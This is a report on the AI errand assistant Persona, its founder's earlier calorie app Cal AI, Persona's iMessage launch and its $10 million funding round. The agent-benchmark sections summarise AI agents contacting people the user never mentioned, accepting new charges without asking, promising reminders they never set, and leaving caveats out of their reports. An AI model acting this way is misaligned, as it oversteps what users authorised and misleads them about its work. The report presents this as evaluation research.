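# Persona: the AI assistant from Cal AI's co-founder and its $10 million funding round

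## Zach Yadegari and Cal AI, 2024 to April 2026

Persona is a startup that makes an AI assistant for everyday errands. Its 19-year-old founder, Zach Yadegari, earlier co-founded Cal AI, an app that estimates a meal's calories from a photograph. In October 2026 Persona announced a $10 million funding round led by the investment firm Vine Ventures. According to CFi.CN's *19岁创始人融资千万推AI隐私可穿戴设备* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, a free beta was already running in iMessage, Apple's messaging service, and the company expected to release a $179 wristband in December. Persona is unrelated to the identity-verification company of the same name.

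Persona is an AI agent, which means it can answer questions and also take actions in other services, such as sending an email, placing an order or booking a restaurant table. A beta is a version opened to users before the finished product is released, so it is likely to have faults and missing features. In a funding round, investors buy stakes in a company. The lead investor usually sets the terms and often invests the most.

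Persona has little history yet, and most of Yadegari's track record is with Cal AI. He helped start Cal AI in May 2024 and later sold it to a larger rival. He still spoke for it publicly when Apple removed it from the App Store for a day in April 2026.

### From a photograph to a calorie count

Traditional calorie trackers require users to enter each food by hand. Cal AI users instead photograph their plate, and software estimates the calories and macronutrients (protein, carbohydrate and fat), according to The Next Web's *MyFitnessPal acquires Cal AI, the viral calorie-tracking app built by teens*. Broadly, such a program identifies the foods in the picture, estimates the weight of each in grams, looks up the calories per gram, multiplies the two, and adds up the results.

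Cal AI used image models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Slashdot's *Two Teenagers Built 'Cal AI', a Photo Calorie App*. It combined them with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant records and gives them to the model along with the question, and drew on open-source databases of food images and calorie values. NeuronFeed's *What is Cal AI?*, which cites no sources, adds that the app uses the phone's depth sensor to estimate the volume of food, and that users can scan a barcode or describe a meal instead of taking a photo.

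The weight estimate is a weak point because any error in it causes a proportional error in the calorie count. If the software reads 200 grams of rice as 150, the calorie figure for the rice will be a quarter too low, even if the database is accurate. *OmniFood-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI models that read food photos, treats weight estimation as a problem of inferring three-dimensional physical properties from two-dimensional pixels. It also tests whether models can recognize the cooking method, which matters because a tablespoon of frying oil adds about 120 calories and is barely visible. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a small and now dated model, identified the right method for 73% of homemade dishes and 47% of packaged foods. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Nutrition and Dietetics* lists other sources of error, including mixed dishes, foods that hide other foods, and poor lighting.

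Fortune (2025) reported that Yadegari has put Cal AI's accuracy at 90%. That figure can't be tested until it is defined, since it could mean that the app names nine foods in ten correctly or that it estimates a meal's calories to within 10%.

Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tested Cal AI and three other apps, MyFitnessPal, LoseIt! and Appediet, on standardized photographs of 102 meals (Nutritional Outlook, *Study Finds Popular AI Calorie-Tracking Apps Underestimate Meal Energy*, 2026). The meals came from a diet study the researchers were already running. They knew what each plate contained because staff in a metabolic kitchen weighed the ingredients to the nearest tenth of a gram. All four apps underestimated the calories, by an average of 250 to 345 per meal, and missed about 30 grams of fat, HealthDay (2026) reported. Fat has about nine calories a gram, so the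 missing fat accounts for about 270 calories, most of the gap. The apps estimated carbohydrate more accurately. When the researchers analyzed more than 200 additional meals, the apps did worse on the high-fat meals of a ketogenic diet.

This is hard to reconcile with 90% accuracy in any sense that matters to a dieter. Errors that are always in the same direction do not cancel out over a week, and someone who logged three such meals a day would miss 750 calories or more. The test was limited to meals from one research program, however, and users who correct the portions by hand should get a more accurate count than they would from the photograph alone.

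In *Validity and Reliability of Photo-Based AI Estimates of Meal Calories and Macronutrients*, Puell and Joshi concluded from a small sample that general-purpose AI models gave reasonable averages but made considerable errors on individual meals. The technology site The Verge ran a test that did not include Cal AI, in which an app called Ladder estimated a carefully measured 355-calorie breakfast at 780 calories, according to a summary in Slashdot's *AI Nutrition Tracking Stinks*.

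### The founders and the influencers

Yadegari started coding at seven. His first sizable venture was a gaming website called Totally Science. More than 5 million people used it while the pandemic kept schools closed or online, and he later sold it for a six-figure sum, according to *MyFitnessPal Acquires Rival AI Nutrition-Tracking App* (Rehfeldt, 2026). He next made an alarm app in which a motivational speaker screamed at the user to get out of bed. Yadegari said in an interview that Coconote transcribed that the app had 20,000 downloads in its first couple of weeks and then stalled.

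Yadegari got the idea for Cal AI after he started working out and found it tedious to type his meals into existing apps, as he explained in The Nightly's *Cal AI*. He took the problem to Henry Langmack, a friend from coding camp, and to Blake Anderson and Jake Castillo, whom he had met on X. Yadegari, the chief executive, and Langmack wrote the code and ran the business from day to day. Anderson, who had already founded two apps with a few million downloads between them, advised on strategy and shared the early costs with Yadegari. Later reports often leave out some of the founders. Ekpotu (2026), in *MyFitnessPal Buys Teens’ Calorie App After 15M Downloads in 2 Years*, names only the two teenagers, Yadegari and Langmack.

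Yadegari said in Fortune that the founders turned down outside investors, so raising money for Persona is a change for him. He was also a student for part of this time. Hindustan Times' *Who is Zach Yadegari?* (2026), a report on Persona, opens with his rejection by 15 universities, but he did get a place elsewhere. He spent the summer of 2025 preparing for college and doubted that he would stay long, according to CNBC Make It's *18-year-old CEO learned to code at age 7* (2025).

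Cal AI grew largely through paid influencers, who show a product to their followers on TikTok or similar services for a fee. The group began with a $2,000 trial of social media marketing and expanded when the response was good. Yadegari said at TechCrunch Disrupt, a startup conference, on October 15, 2026, that one early influencer campaign had brought in about 1,000 new users in two days (El Khyat, 2026, *A 19 years old built a $30 million app*). This is Yadegari's own figure, and it is hard to tell whether the campaign made money without knowing its cost or the share of those users who went on to pay.

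A thousand users in two days is 500 a day. By May 2025 the app was getting 20,000 to 30,000 downloads a day, according to Latka, a database of company figures that drew partly on an interview with the chief executive. By then Cal AI was paying 250 influencers a regular retainer rather than a fee per post, and was spending a mid-six-figure sum on marketing each month. If that sum was about $500,000, it equalled roughly a sixth of the $2.9 million that Latka lists as revenue for April.

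Many people who downloaded the app had a reason to pay quickly, because free users could not get the feature that the influencers were showing. Food scan results require a subscription, according to the App Store listing, Viral Development's *Cal AI*.

### How much Cal AI earned

Cal AI was a private company, and nearly all its published revenue figures come from its founders or its buyer. Early in 2025, Yadegari claimed 5 million downloads and more than $2 million in revenue in a single month. TechCrunch said in *Photo calorie app Cal AI, downloaded over a million times* that it could not validate either number. A year later, three larger figures were circulating.

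MyFitnessPal, the calorie-tracking company that bought Cal AI, put Cal AI's annual revenue at over $30 million in TechCrunch's *MyFitnessPal has acquired Cal AI, the viral calorie app built by teens*, and MyFitnessPal's law firm, Benesch (2026), repeated the figure. Yadegari claimed over $40 million in sales in 12 months in Founded's *What started as a weekend project in high school*. El Khyat's report from Disrupt gives the lowest figure, over $30 million across two years.

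| Figure | Period | Who reported it | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over $30 million in revenue | One year | TechCrunch, Benesch | MyFitnessPal |
| Over $40 million in sales | The last 12 months, as of the sale announcement | Founded, Rehfeldt | Yadegari, in Founded |
| Over $30 million in revenue | Two years | El Khyat | Report on Yadegari's conference talk |
| About $1.4 million in gross profit | One month, 2025 | CNBC Make It | Company documents |

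The first two figures may describe the same business. "Sales" can mean everything customers paid, and "revenue" can mean what was left after the app stores took their commission. Apple's commission is 15 to 30%, which would leave $28 million to $34 million of $40 million in sales. No source confirms this reading, and the two figures could cover different months.

The two-year figure does not fit with either of them and is probably a misreading. MyFitnessPal said Cal AI had reached over $30 million in annual revenue "in under two years", which a reporter could easily mistake for a two-year total. *MyFitnessPal Acquires Food Tracking App Cal AI* (Deer, 2026) also leaves the period unclear, crediting the "two-year-old startup" with more than $40 million without giving a time span.

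CNBC has the best evidence because its reporters saw documents. Those showed a gross profit of $1.4 million a month after the app stores' commission, or about $17 million a year. If the commission was the only cost deducted, customers were paying $20 million to $24 million a year, and more if the company also subtracted other costs, such as fees for AI models. The documents therefore support annual sales in the tens of millions of dollars but do not establish the $40 million figure, although the app may well have kept growing after CNBC saw them.

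### The sale to MyFitnessPal

MyFitnessPal, which is owned by the private equity firm Francisco Partners, announced its purchase of Cal AI on March 2, 2026. MyFitnessPal is much larger than Cal AI was, and Deer cites an estimate of $13 million for its monthly revenue. Some reports place the deal in late 2025. According to Appetizer Mobile (2026), the two companies closed it that December after almost a year of talks, then waited until March to make it public.

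MyFitnessPal kept Cal AI as a separate app and connected it to MyFitnessPal's database of 20 million foods. It also kept the staff, which Appetizer Mobile lists as seven employees, including Yadegari, and a small team of contractors. Fortune had reported a team of more than 30 the previous September. Contractors may account for some of the difference.

Neither side disclosed the price, and the two figures given in press coverage are not good evidence of what Yadegari received. PiunikaWeb (2026) wrote of a "reported nine-figure deal", meaning at least $100 million, without saying who had reported it. The headline of IBTimes UK's *19-Year-Old Sold His AI App for $30M at 19* (2026) gives a price of $30 million, but most of the coverage gives that figure as the app's revenue, so IBTimes UK may have confused the two.

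### The alleged data breach

On March 9, a week after the announcement, a user named "vibecodelegend" claimed on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data, to have taken the records of more than 3 million Cal AI users. The files allegedly held names, dates of birth, heights and weights, PIN codes, subscription details, meal logs and 2.8 million email addresses. Hackread's *MyFitnessPal-Owned Cal AI Hit by Data Breach Affecting 3M Users* (2026) examined the data and found "strong indications that the claims may be credible", but could not verify them. Cal AI had not replied to Hackread's questions by the time of publication.

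Researchers at Cybernews, another security news site, also judged that the data looked legitimate, according to SC Media. The SC Media report links the leak to a misconfigured Google Firebase instance. Firebase is a service where developers store an app's data and write the rules for who may read it. If those rules are too loose, a stranger can copy the records without breaking any encryption. The two accounts give different sizes for the leak, 12 gigabytes and 14.59 gigabytes.

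The leak was probably real, since two separate examinations support this. Cal AI had not confirmed it in either report, and the evidence for its cause is weaker than the evidence for the leak itself. It is also unclear when the database became exposed, which matters for blame because the founding team built the app but MyFitnessPal had owned it since December.

### Apple removes the app

In mid-April Apple removed Cal AI from the App Store. The problem became public when an independent developer called Arib posted a screenshot of Cal AI's payment screen on X. The screen looked like Apple's own, but the payment went through Stripe, an online payments company, using a private integration from Superwall, which supplies payment screens to app makers. According to PiunikaWeb, Arib wrote that the arrangement earned more, partly because of lower fees and partly because users found it harder to cancel.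 Persona also uses Stripe for purchases.

Apple's commission on the $29.99 annual subscription that Fortune listed in 2025 would be $4.50 to $9.00, compared with $1.17 under Stripe's standard charge of 2.9% plus 30 cents.

Apple gave specific reasons for removing Cal AI, though many observers assumed it was punishing the app for avoiding its commission. Since a court ruling in its dispute with the game company Epic Games, Apple has had to let US developers send customers to outside payment systems. Cult of Mac's *Why did Apple suddenly remove a top fitness app?* (2026) explains that an app like Cal AI must still offer Apple's in-app purchase next to the outside option, and that Cal AI had removed Apple's option.

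The remaining complaints were about how the app presented its prices, and they would have applied whichever company processed the payment. MacRumors' *Apple Pulled Cal AI for Deceptive Billing Design, Not External Payments* (2026) lists them. The payment screen showed a calculated weekly price more prominently than the amount the customer would be charged. A $29.99 annual subscription, for instance, would appear as 58 cents a week. A switch for the free trial did not make clear that the subscription would renew automatically. When a user declined the first offer, the app showed a different one. Apple also cited many negative reviews about confusing payments.

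Cal AI fixed the problems and was back within a day. The episode did no visible damage to its popularity, and MacRumors found it at number four in the Health and Fitness chart the following week.

Responsibility is harder to assign than some of the coverage implies. MyFitnessPal had owned Cal AI for about four months by then, so the corporate responsibility was MyFitnessPal's. But it had kept Yadegari and the team when it bought the app, and Yadegari announced the app's return, which suggests the original team was still close to the product. PiunikaWeb noted that users had been complaining about surprise charges before the removal. There is no account of who designed the payment screen, who approved it, or whether it predated the sale, and MyFitnessPal and Cal AI did not answer press questions. It would be fair to ask Yadegari about the episode, but this evidence does not show that the deceptive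 design was his decision.

IBTimes UK reported that by June 12 Yadegari was promoting another venture, an alarm clock from a brand called Flow, meant to address young people's endless scrolling. Persona was founded soon after he left Cal AI, according to CFi.CN.

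## The assistant opens in iMessage, August to September 2026

Yadegari left MyFitnessPal in June 2026 and then started work on Persona, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *जैक याडेगरी कौन हैं* (2026). He said he went back to work because he was bored. In a post quoted by the Chinese trade site RFID世界网 in *APP卖了上亿元后，这个海外天才做了一款AI手环，对标的不是Whoop，而是豆包手机* (2026), he wrote that after selling Cal AI he had decided to focus on his hobbies and stay out of business, but that this lasted three weeks. He was probably counting from his departure in June, not from the sale in December, and the break may have been only partial, since he promoted the Flow alarm clock in June.

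Persona raised money in August and was public by mid-September. RFID世界网 reported on September 18 that Yadegari had recently announced it, and that the assistant was free to use and the wristband was available for preorder. At most three and a half months passed between Yadegari's departure and the launch. That is quick but plausible, since a startup can rent an AI model from a larger company and build only the software around it.

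### Functions and integrations

At launch, Persona had no separate app. Users text the assistant in iMessage, and it works on the request in the background. It can order food and rides, book travel, answer emails and questions, keep notes and run multi-step errands, according to *19 лет, $10 млн и ИИ на запястье* (Antipov, 2026), a report from a Russian security news site. RFID世界网 gives examples of requests, such as ordering the items in a shopping cart, cancelling an app subscription, arranging an airport pickup, or asking the user's wife what she wants for dinner and booking a restaurant.

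An integration is a connection that lets the assistant read from or act in another service. RFID世界网 lists eleven:

- Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Meet and Google Chrome
- Uber, Uber Eats and DoorDash
- Slack, Microsoft Teams and Notion
- ChatGPT

This list gives little detail about what each integration can do. A Gmail integration, for example, might only search the inbox or might also send mail. Neither outlet describes trying the assistant, so the functions and integrations are still the company's claims.

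Chrome may be the most important entry, because an agent that can operate a browser can use websites that have no integration. RFID世界网 argues that this suits markets outside China, where many businesses run on open websites and email, while Chinese services mostly operate inside closed apps. RFID世界网 labels the ChatGPT entry as the underlying model, which would mean that OpenAI's technology interprets the requests, but ChatGPT could also be another service that users can connect.

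### One request, step by step

According to the company, the dinner request arrives as a text through iMessage, a model on Persona's servers processes it, and the owner confirms any purchase. The two reports do not describe the steps in between, but agents of this kind generally work similarly.

The agent first has to interpret the message. "Ask my wife what she wants for dinner and book a table" leaves out her contact details, the time, the neighborhood and the budget. The agent can look for these in the calendar, the contacts or its record of earlier conversations, or it can ask. It can go wrong by guessing, or by missing something the user would expect it to check, such as a school concert in the calendar at seven. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on everyday requests, gives an example of a missed check. A user who planned to buy a cabin near Asheville,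 North Carolina, for short-term rental asked for a quick check of the market. The model, GPT-6 Sol, noted that the property had to be legally eligible but never checked whether local rules allowed such rentals.

Next the agent has to reach the wife. It could email her through Gmail or text her from its own number. How Persona would reach her is unclear, since none of its eleven integrations is for sending texts from the user's own account. She may take hours to reply, and the agent has to keep the errand open until she does. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) observed AI models that offered to set a reminder in such cases and then didn't. They also saw agents write to people the user had never mentioned, including one that emailed a second venue because the first had suggested it.

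Once the wife has answered, the agent picks a restaurant and tries to book. None of Persona's reported integrations is a restaurant-booking service, so it would probably use Chrome, where it has to read the page, click and type as a person would. This is more fragile than using an integration, because many websites try to block automated visitors. An integration would send a structured request to the restaurant service's software and get back a definite answer.

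Persona asks its user to confirm purchases, but table reservations are often free, and neither report makes clear whether the assistant would ask before making one. If the restaurant's site adds a deposit after the user has approved the booking, the agent should stop and ask again. In the tests by Olieslagers and colleagues, models with only basic instructions tended to accept the new charge and mention it afterwards.

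Finally, the agent reports back, and the worst failure at this step is to announce a booking that the restaurant never received. A less obvious failure is to leave out something the agent knows, such as a cancellation fee. Huang and colleagues found that such omissions were common even among the strongest models. For instance, GPT-6.1 Sol discovered that an official wage figure for software developers also covered software testers, but reported the figure without saying so.

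Small failure rates add up over an errand like this. If each of the five steps worked 95% of the time and the failures were independent, the whole errand would succeed about 77% of the time.

### How often agents finish everyday tasks

None of the tests below included Persona. Olieslagers and colleagues explain that such products are hard for outsiders to test because the commercial assistants most like their own run only inside their makers' services and offer no way to connect a test program. The available evidence therefore covers the AI models that such assistants use and a few comparable products.

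*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) is the test that most closely matches booking a table. It gave agents 153 tasks on 144 live websites, including purchases, reservations and job applications. To avoid placing real orders, the researchers had a person complete each task first and identify the final message the browser sends to the website. When an agent reached that point, their software recorded the message and blocked it. An AI judge then compared the agent's run with the person's.

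The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. No model completed more than 30.8% of the travel tasks, and 68 of the 153 tasks were not completed by any model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the judge and might have favored its own work, but human reviewers gave it a similar score of 34.6%.

Failed runs were often long. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 64 browser actions when it succeeded and 120 when it failed, often because it kept retrying against a site's bot defenses. Six of the eight models also failed many times at the final confirmation page, where they had the order ready but did not submit it.

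These figures probably understate what Persona could do in September. Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in the test, a direct integration with Uber or DoorDash avoids the browser, and an agent that stops at the last page may continue once the user replies "yes". But Zhang and colleagues left out some of the hardest cases, such as websites that require a code sent to the user's phone.

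EverydayBench, from November, covers much newer models. Huang and colleagues wrote 77 tasks, such as choosing a product, planning a trip or compiling a table, and ran 23 combinations of model and agent software on each. They graded the finished work and checked its claims against the web pages the agent cited. To pass, an agent needed an overall score of at least 85% and at least three out of five on every part of the work.

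Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 42 of 77 tasks (54.55%). The pass rate across all combinations was 32.3%. Fable did best on planning, at 66.67%, and both leaders scored only 48% on comparing options. Many of the failures were minor. Among the strongest systems, 72% of the marks below five were fours, and the most common research fault was a claim that went slightly beyond its source. A restaurant suggestion with one unsupported detail may still be useful, unlike a booking for the wrong evening.

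The software around the model also made a large difference. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32.47% of the tasks when run in OpenAI's Codex and 12.99% when run in Qwen Code. Knowing which model Persona uses would therefore not be enough to predict how reliable the assistant is.

Olieslagers and colleagues at Wajo AI, which makes a personal assistant called Fo, studied that surrounding software directly. They built a simulated world of businesses with websites, inboxes and phone lines, and measured completion on 104 errands with built-in setbacks, such as a vendor who never replies. Another 60 tasks contained a trap, such as a private detail that the agent might repeat in a group email. Each system attempted every task three times, and a simulated user answered the agents' questions. To identify agents that simply refused to act, the researchers also included matched versions of the traps in which going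 ahead was correct.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fo | 71% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, basic instructions | 64% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, basic instructions | 51% | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash, basic instructions | 50% | 59% |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | 42% | 74% |

Fo was safer but needed more replies from the user on the trap tasks, at 0.82 per run compared with 0.23 to 0.50 for the models with basic instructions. It also went ahead slightly less often when it should have, at 91% compared with 94% to 95%.

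Wajo wrote the tasks and built the world in which its own product came first, so someone else needs to confirm the ranking. OpenClaw also had fewer tools than Fo, which accounts for part of the gap. The trap figures do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, because the researchers designed those tasks to provoke mistakes. Even Wajo's product left 29% of the errands unfinished.

A good agent in late 2026 is likely to fail a substantial share of difficult errands, perhaps a third to a half. Simple orders through a direct integration should go better, though none of these tests measured them separately. Persona's place in that range is unknown.

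### Working inside Apple's Messages app

A startup that uses iMessage doesn't have to persuade people to install another app. Gadget Hacks describes how this works for Poke, an assistant from The Interaction Company of California. A user enters a phone number on Poke's website, and in under a minute the assistant appears as a conversation in Messages. The assistant can also text first, for example when the user's wife replies about dinner.

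The drawback is that Apple controls the channel. *Apple’s Messages app on iPhone now has a third-party AI agent* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that Apple approved Poke for Messages in June 2026, the first time it had officially allowed an outside AI agent in the app. Poke gained access through Messages for Business, which Apple originally built for companies to talk to their customers (AppleInsider, 2026).

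Approval took several months and came with conditions. According to InternetUA's *Apple інтегрує сторонній ШІ в iMessage* (2026), Poke had to identify itself clearly as AI, make live human support available and redesign its messages to fit Apple's style. It also pays Apple an undisclosed fixed fee for each user, which iGeeksBlog (2026) describes as a new distribution cost for AI startups that want to be in Messages.

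Neither RFID世界网 nor Antipov mentions Apple approving Persona. If Persona has approval on similar terms, it owes Apple money for every user of a free product. If it reaches iMessage some other way, it has less assurance that Apple will let it stay. Cal AI got back into the App Store quickly by fixing its payment screen, but if Persona lost access to iMessage, it would have to move its users to another channel. The separate app that Antipov reports is in preparation could be that channel.

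A platform's terms can change, as they did on WhatsApp. Its owner, Meta, blocked other companies' general-purpose chatbots, according to Gadget Hacks. InternetUA reports that Poke still works on WhatsApp in some countries, but that Meta sharply raised its charges for outside agents in response to European regulation. Apple's fee is reportedly much lower.

Apple is also a competitor. In March, Bloomberg reported in *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* (2026) that Apple planned to let outside assistants work through Siri in iOS 27, its next iPhone software. On June 8, days after the Poke approval, Apple introduced a rebuilt assistant, Siri AI. It held Siri AI back from iPhones and iPads in the European Union, where regulators had rejected its proposals for supporting other companies' assistants alongside it, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for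 iOS 27* (2026). Lovejoy (2026) reported in *If Apple's AI suggestions in Messages annoys you, there's a solution* that by October a test version of iOS 27.2 had Siri AI suggesting actions inside Messages. Apple is thus admitting outside agents on its own terms while building similar features into the same app.

### Other assistants that work by text

When Persona launched, its competitors already included Poke, Chorus, Folk's *an ai assistant that lives in your imessage*, and Instinct, a startup whose assistant takes calls and texts. Folk and Chorus advertise much the same errands as Persona.

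| Assistant | Channels | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | iMessage | Free in beta |
| Folk | iMessage, Telegram, WhatsApp | $20 or $100 a month |
| Chorus | iMessage, WhatsApp, Slack, Microsoft Teams | Three-day free trial, then $20 a month for the Pro plan |

Folk gives each user a dedicated number to save as a contact. Chorus can join group chats, where it compares calendars and runs votes on travel plans. It advertises connections to more than 70 tools, compared with Persona's reported eleven, and uses a browser for restaurant sites such as OpenTable. These are the companies' own descriptions, and neither Folk nor Chorus was in the tests above. Their extra channels would at least reduce the disruption if Apple changed its rules.

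Chorus's $20 buys a monthly allowance of credits with automatic top-ups, so a heavy user could pay more. Chorus probably charges this way because every errand costs the company money. In ClawBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $7.51 in model fees per task, so $20 would cover fewer than three tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna cost only about 10 cents a task in EverydayBench, so $20 would cover about 200, but it passed only a third of the benchmark's tasks. Persona's assistant is free, so the company has to cover these costs itself until it earns money in other ways, such as the sponsored results it plans to show shoppers.

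## The October 2026 funding round

Persona's $10 million round became public on October 8, 2026, about two months before the wristband's planned release. Vine Ventures led the round. The other investors were the investment firm Collective Global and Cory Levy, who founded Z Fellows, a program for young entrepreneurs. CFi.CN and Antipov agree on these facts.

F4 Fund's *Collective Global*, a profile in an online investor directory, instead lists Collective Global as co-leading a seed round with Vine and Levy, citing the business magazine Inc. But it also lists Persona as a cybersecurity company, probably because of a mix-up with the identity-verification firm, so the case for Vine as the only lead investor is stronger. The profile is probably right to call it a seed round, since that is usually a startup's first substantial investment, before Series A and later rounds, and Yadegari had left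 MyFitnessPal only four months earlier.

### The investors

Eric Reiner and Dan Povitsky founded Vine in New York in 2020. It backs young technology companies in the US, Israel and Latin America, usually with a first check of $1 million to $10 million, according to a press release from Vine Ventures (2022). At the time, the firm had just closed a $140 million fund, bringing its assets under management to $243 million. If its first checks are still that size, Vine could have supplied most of Persona's round.

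Levy's Z Fellows runs a one-week program for students and other young founders, many of whom are building something on nights and weekends. A participant interviewed in Boring Business Nerd's *Inside Z Fellows with Ali Debow* (2024) said that the program selects people more for their ambition and talent than for the current version of their project. Levy had also invested in an earlier AI wearable, Friend, as part of a $2.5 million round in July 2024, according to Sacra's *Friend*. Friend's pendant listens all the time and acts as a companion, while Persona says its band will listen only when the wearer activates it.

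Collective Global launched in 2023 with more than $1 billion under management. Large institutional investors own it jointly with its managers, according to its launch announcement. F4 Fund names two California public pension funds and the British fund Railpen among those investors. Much of Collective Global's business is buying stakes in other venture capital firms. Its arm Amplo also invests directly in seed and Series A startups, which is where Persona would fit.

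### The valuation and the August money

CFi.CN and Antipov don't report Persona's valuation, what share of the company the investors received, or how much each investor put in. The valuation depends on the share sold as well as the amount raised. If the investors received 20% of the company for their $10 million, for example, it would be worth $50 million, including the new money. If they received 10%, it would be worth $100 million.

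It is also unknown whether Persona has raised $10 million in total or $15 million. On September 18, three weeks before the announcement, RFID世界网 reported that Persona had raised $5 million in August from undisclosed investors. Startups often raise a round in stages and announce the total at the end, so the $5 million could be part of the $10 million. The short gap between the two makes this plausible. But neither October report mentions the August money, and RFID世界网, the only source for it, credits its article only to "the internet".

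A Form D filing might settle the question. US companies that sell shares privately usually have to send the Securities and Exchange Commission this short notice, which gives the amount sold and the date of the first sale.

### Users and preorders

Yadegari told reporters that several thousand people were using the free beta and that preorders for the band had brought in a five-figure dollar sum. Both figures come from the company, and nobody outside it has confirmed them.

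A five-figure sum, from $10,000 to $99,999, would be between 56 and 558 bands at $179 each, paid in full. CFi.CN's phrase "tens of thousands of dollars" suggests the total was not at the very bottom of that range, since $20,000 would be about 112 bands. The number of buyers could be higher if Persona offered discounts or took only a deposit. Preorders had been open for at least 20 days by the time of the announcement, so even 558 bands would average no more than 28 a day.

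The user figure is hard to interpret without a definition. It could count everyone who has ever texted the assistant or only those who use it every week, and with a free product the difference is often large. Either way, it is a slow start by Yadegari's standards, since Cal AI was getting at least 20,000 downloads a day in May 2025, a year after its founding. However, a company may deliberately keep a beta small while it fixes faults.

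Pocket, a device that records conversations and turns them into notes, drew a stronger response at a similar stage. Its concept video in late 2024 brought in thousands of preorders, according to Pulse 2.0's *Pocket Raises $11 Million To Expand Personal AI Assistant Device*.

### The claim to have passed Instinct

In September, as preorders began, Yadegari announced on X that Persona's revenue had passed that of Instinct, a far better-funded startup with a similar assistant. RFID世界网 agreed that the statement was true but called it a bit of a trick. Instinct's software was free and still in testing, and the company had no device to sell, so unless it had other income, Persona needed only one $179 preorder to pass it.

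Even then, the claim is true only if preorders count as revenue. Under standard accounting rules, a company generally records revenue when it delivers the product, and until then it owes the customer the goods or a refund. Persona had not shipped any bands, so by that measure it had no revenue from them either.

Usage would be a better comparison, and Instinct was well ahead. It had more than 100,000 active testers in September, while Persona reported several thousand users in October. Instinct had also considered earning money later from subscriptions for heavy business users or from commissions paid by the sellers of the flights and meals its agent orders.

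### Other rounds in 2026

Instinct announced on September 28 that it had raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation from investors including Sequoia Capital, Benchmark and Coatue. *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) reported that the company had raised $250 million a month earlier at a quarter of that valuation. Town, which makes AI assistants with their own avatars and personalities, raised $55 million from Andreessen Horowitz and Forerunner, according to *Town’s AI assistants learn your life* (Lazarus, 2026).

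Startups that make wearables or recorders raised sums closer to Persona's. The largest of these rounds was Sandbar's $23 million for a voice note-taking ring (UC Today, 2026). Pocket raised $11 million from Accel, the startup program Y Combinator and others (Fortune, 2026). The founder of Clair Health also raised $11 million, for a wristband that tracks hormones (Lazarus, 2026).

| Company | Product | Amount | Date in 2026 |
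|---|---|---|---|
| Instinct | Assistant reached by phone and text | $1 billion | September |
| Town | Assistants with avatars | $55 million | June |
| Sandbar | Ring for voice notes and AI conversation | $23 million | March |
| Pocket | Conversation recorder | $11 million | June |
| Clair Health | Hormone-tracking wristband | $11 million | June |
| Persona | Errand assistant and wristband | $10 million | October |

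Much of the difference between Persona and Sandbar comes from their being at different funding stages. The $23 million was Sandbar's Series A. Sandbar had raised $3 million in early 2024 and a $10 million seed round, the same size as Persona's, in early 2025, according to Chowdhry, in *Sandbar*. But that seed round came more than a year before Sandbar's ring was due to ship, and by the ship date the company had raised a total of $36 million. Persona expects to ship two months after announcing its seed round. It may have a simpler device or a faster supplier, but it has less room for a delay or a faulty first batch.

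Pocket raised about as much as Persona, but its recorder had been on sale since October 2025, so its investors could look at actual sales. Persona's investors had a beta and some preorders to look at, though Yadegari's record with Cal AI may have made up for this.

Instinct's round is a hundred times the size of Persona's, and the difference in user numbers explains only part of that. Instinct has raised $1.25 billion over two rounds, or about $12,500 for each of 100,000 testers. Assuming Persona has 5,000 users, its $10 million comes to $2,000 each. Instinct's valuation quadrupled in a month while it was charging users nothing, so investors were presumably paying for what they expect it to become.

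Instinct may also need more money. Its agent has its own virtual phone and computer, and the company has added a concierge service that handles phone calls about matters such as doctor's appointments and disputed bills. Dotson counts about a dozen prominent products in this market, including versions of ChatGPT, Grok and Siri and an agent from Meta, all backed by very large companies. Dotson does not name Persona among the rivals.

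### How long $10 million could last

Cal AI had paying subscribers while it grew. Persona has to run a free assistant and manufacture the bands before it has much income.

Persona has not published its spending, so the two rates below are assumptions.

- **$250,000 a month.** This might pay for ten employees at $15,000 each, with $100,000 left for AI models, servers and work on the band. The $10 million would last 40 months, until early 2030.
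- **$1 million a month.** This might be $500,000 for marketing, roughly what Cal AI was spending in 2025, and the same again for everything else. The money would last ten months, until August 2027.

If the August money was separate, $15 million would last 60 months at the lower rate and 15 months at the higher one. Yadegari may also be able to put in his own money. RFID世界网 valued the sale of Cal AI at $50 million to $100 million, though it named no source. Preorders make little difference, since even $99,999 would cover only 12 days at the lower rate, and Persona has to spend some of it on making the bands.

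The choice of AI model could matter more than the payroll. Suppose 5,000 users each ask for 20 errands a month, for a total of 100,000. GPT-5.6 Luna cost 10 cents per task in EverydayBench, and at that rate the model fees would be $10,000 a month. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged $7.51 per task in ClawBench, which would raise the fees to $751,000 a month and use up the $10 million in just over 13 months, before any salaries. Persona's real cost is probably nearer the low end, since many requests are simpler than the tasks in those tests. But the cost rises with the number of users, and if Persona had as many users as Instinct has testers, even GPT-5.6 Luna would cost $200,000 a month.

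### Reasons to invest and reasons for doubt

Neither CFi.CN nor Antipov quotes any of the investors, so their reasons have to be inferred. The obvious one is Yadegari's success with Cal AI. Vine Ventures says on its website that one partner, Barak Kaufman, spends most of his time with founders at the idea stage, particularly those who have sold a company and are deciding what to do next. Another partner, Adam Valkin, looks for early-stage AI apps in areas such as commerce. Yadegari fits both descriptions, but it is unclear which partner handled the deal.

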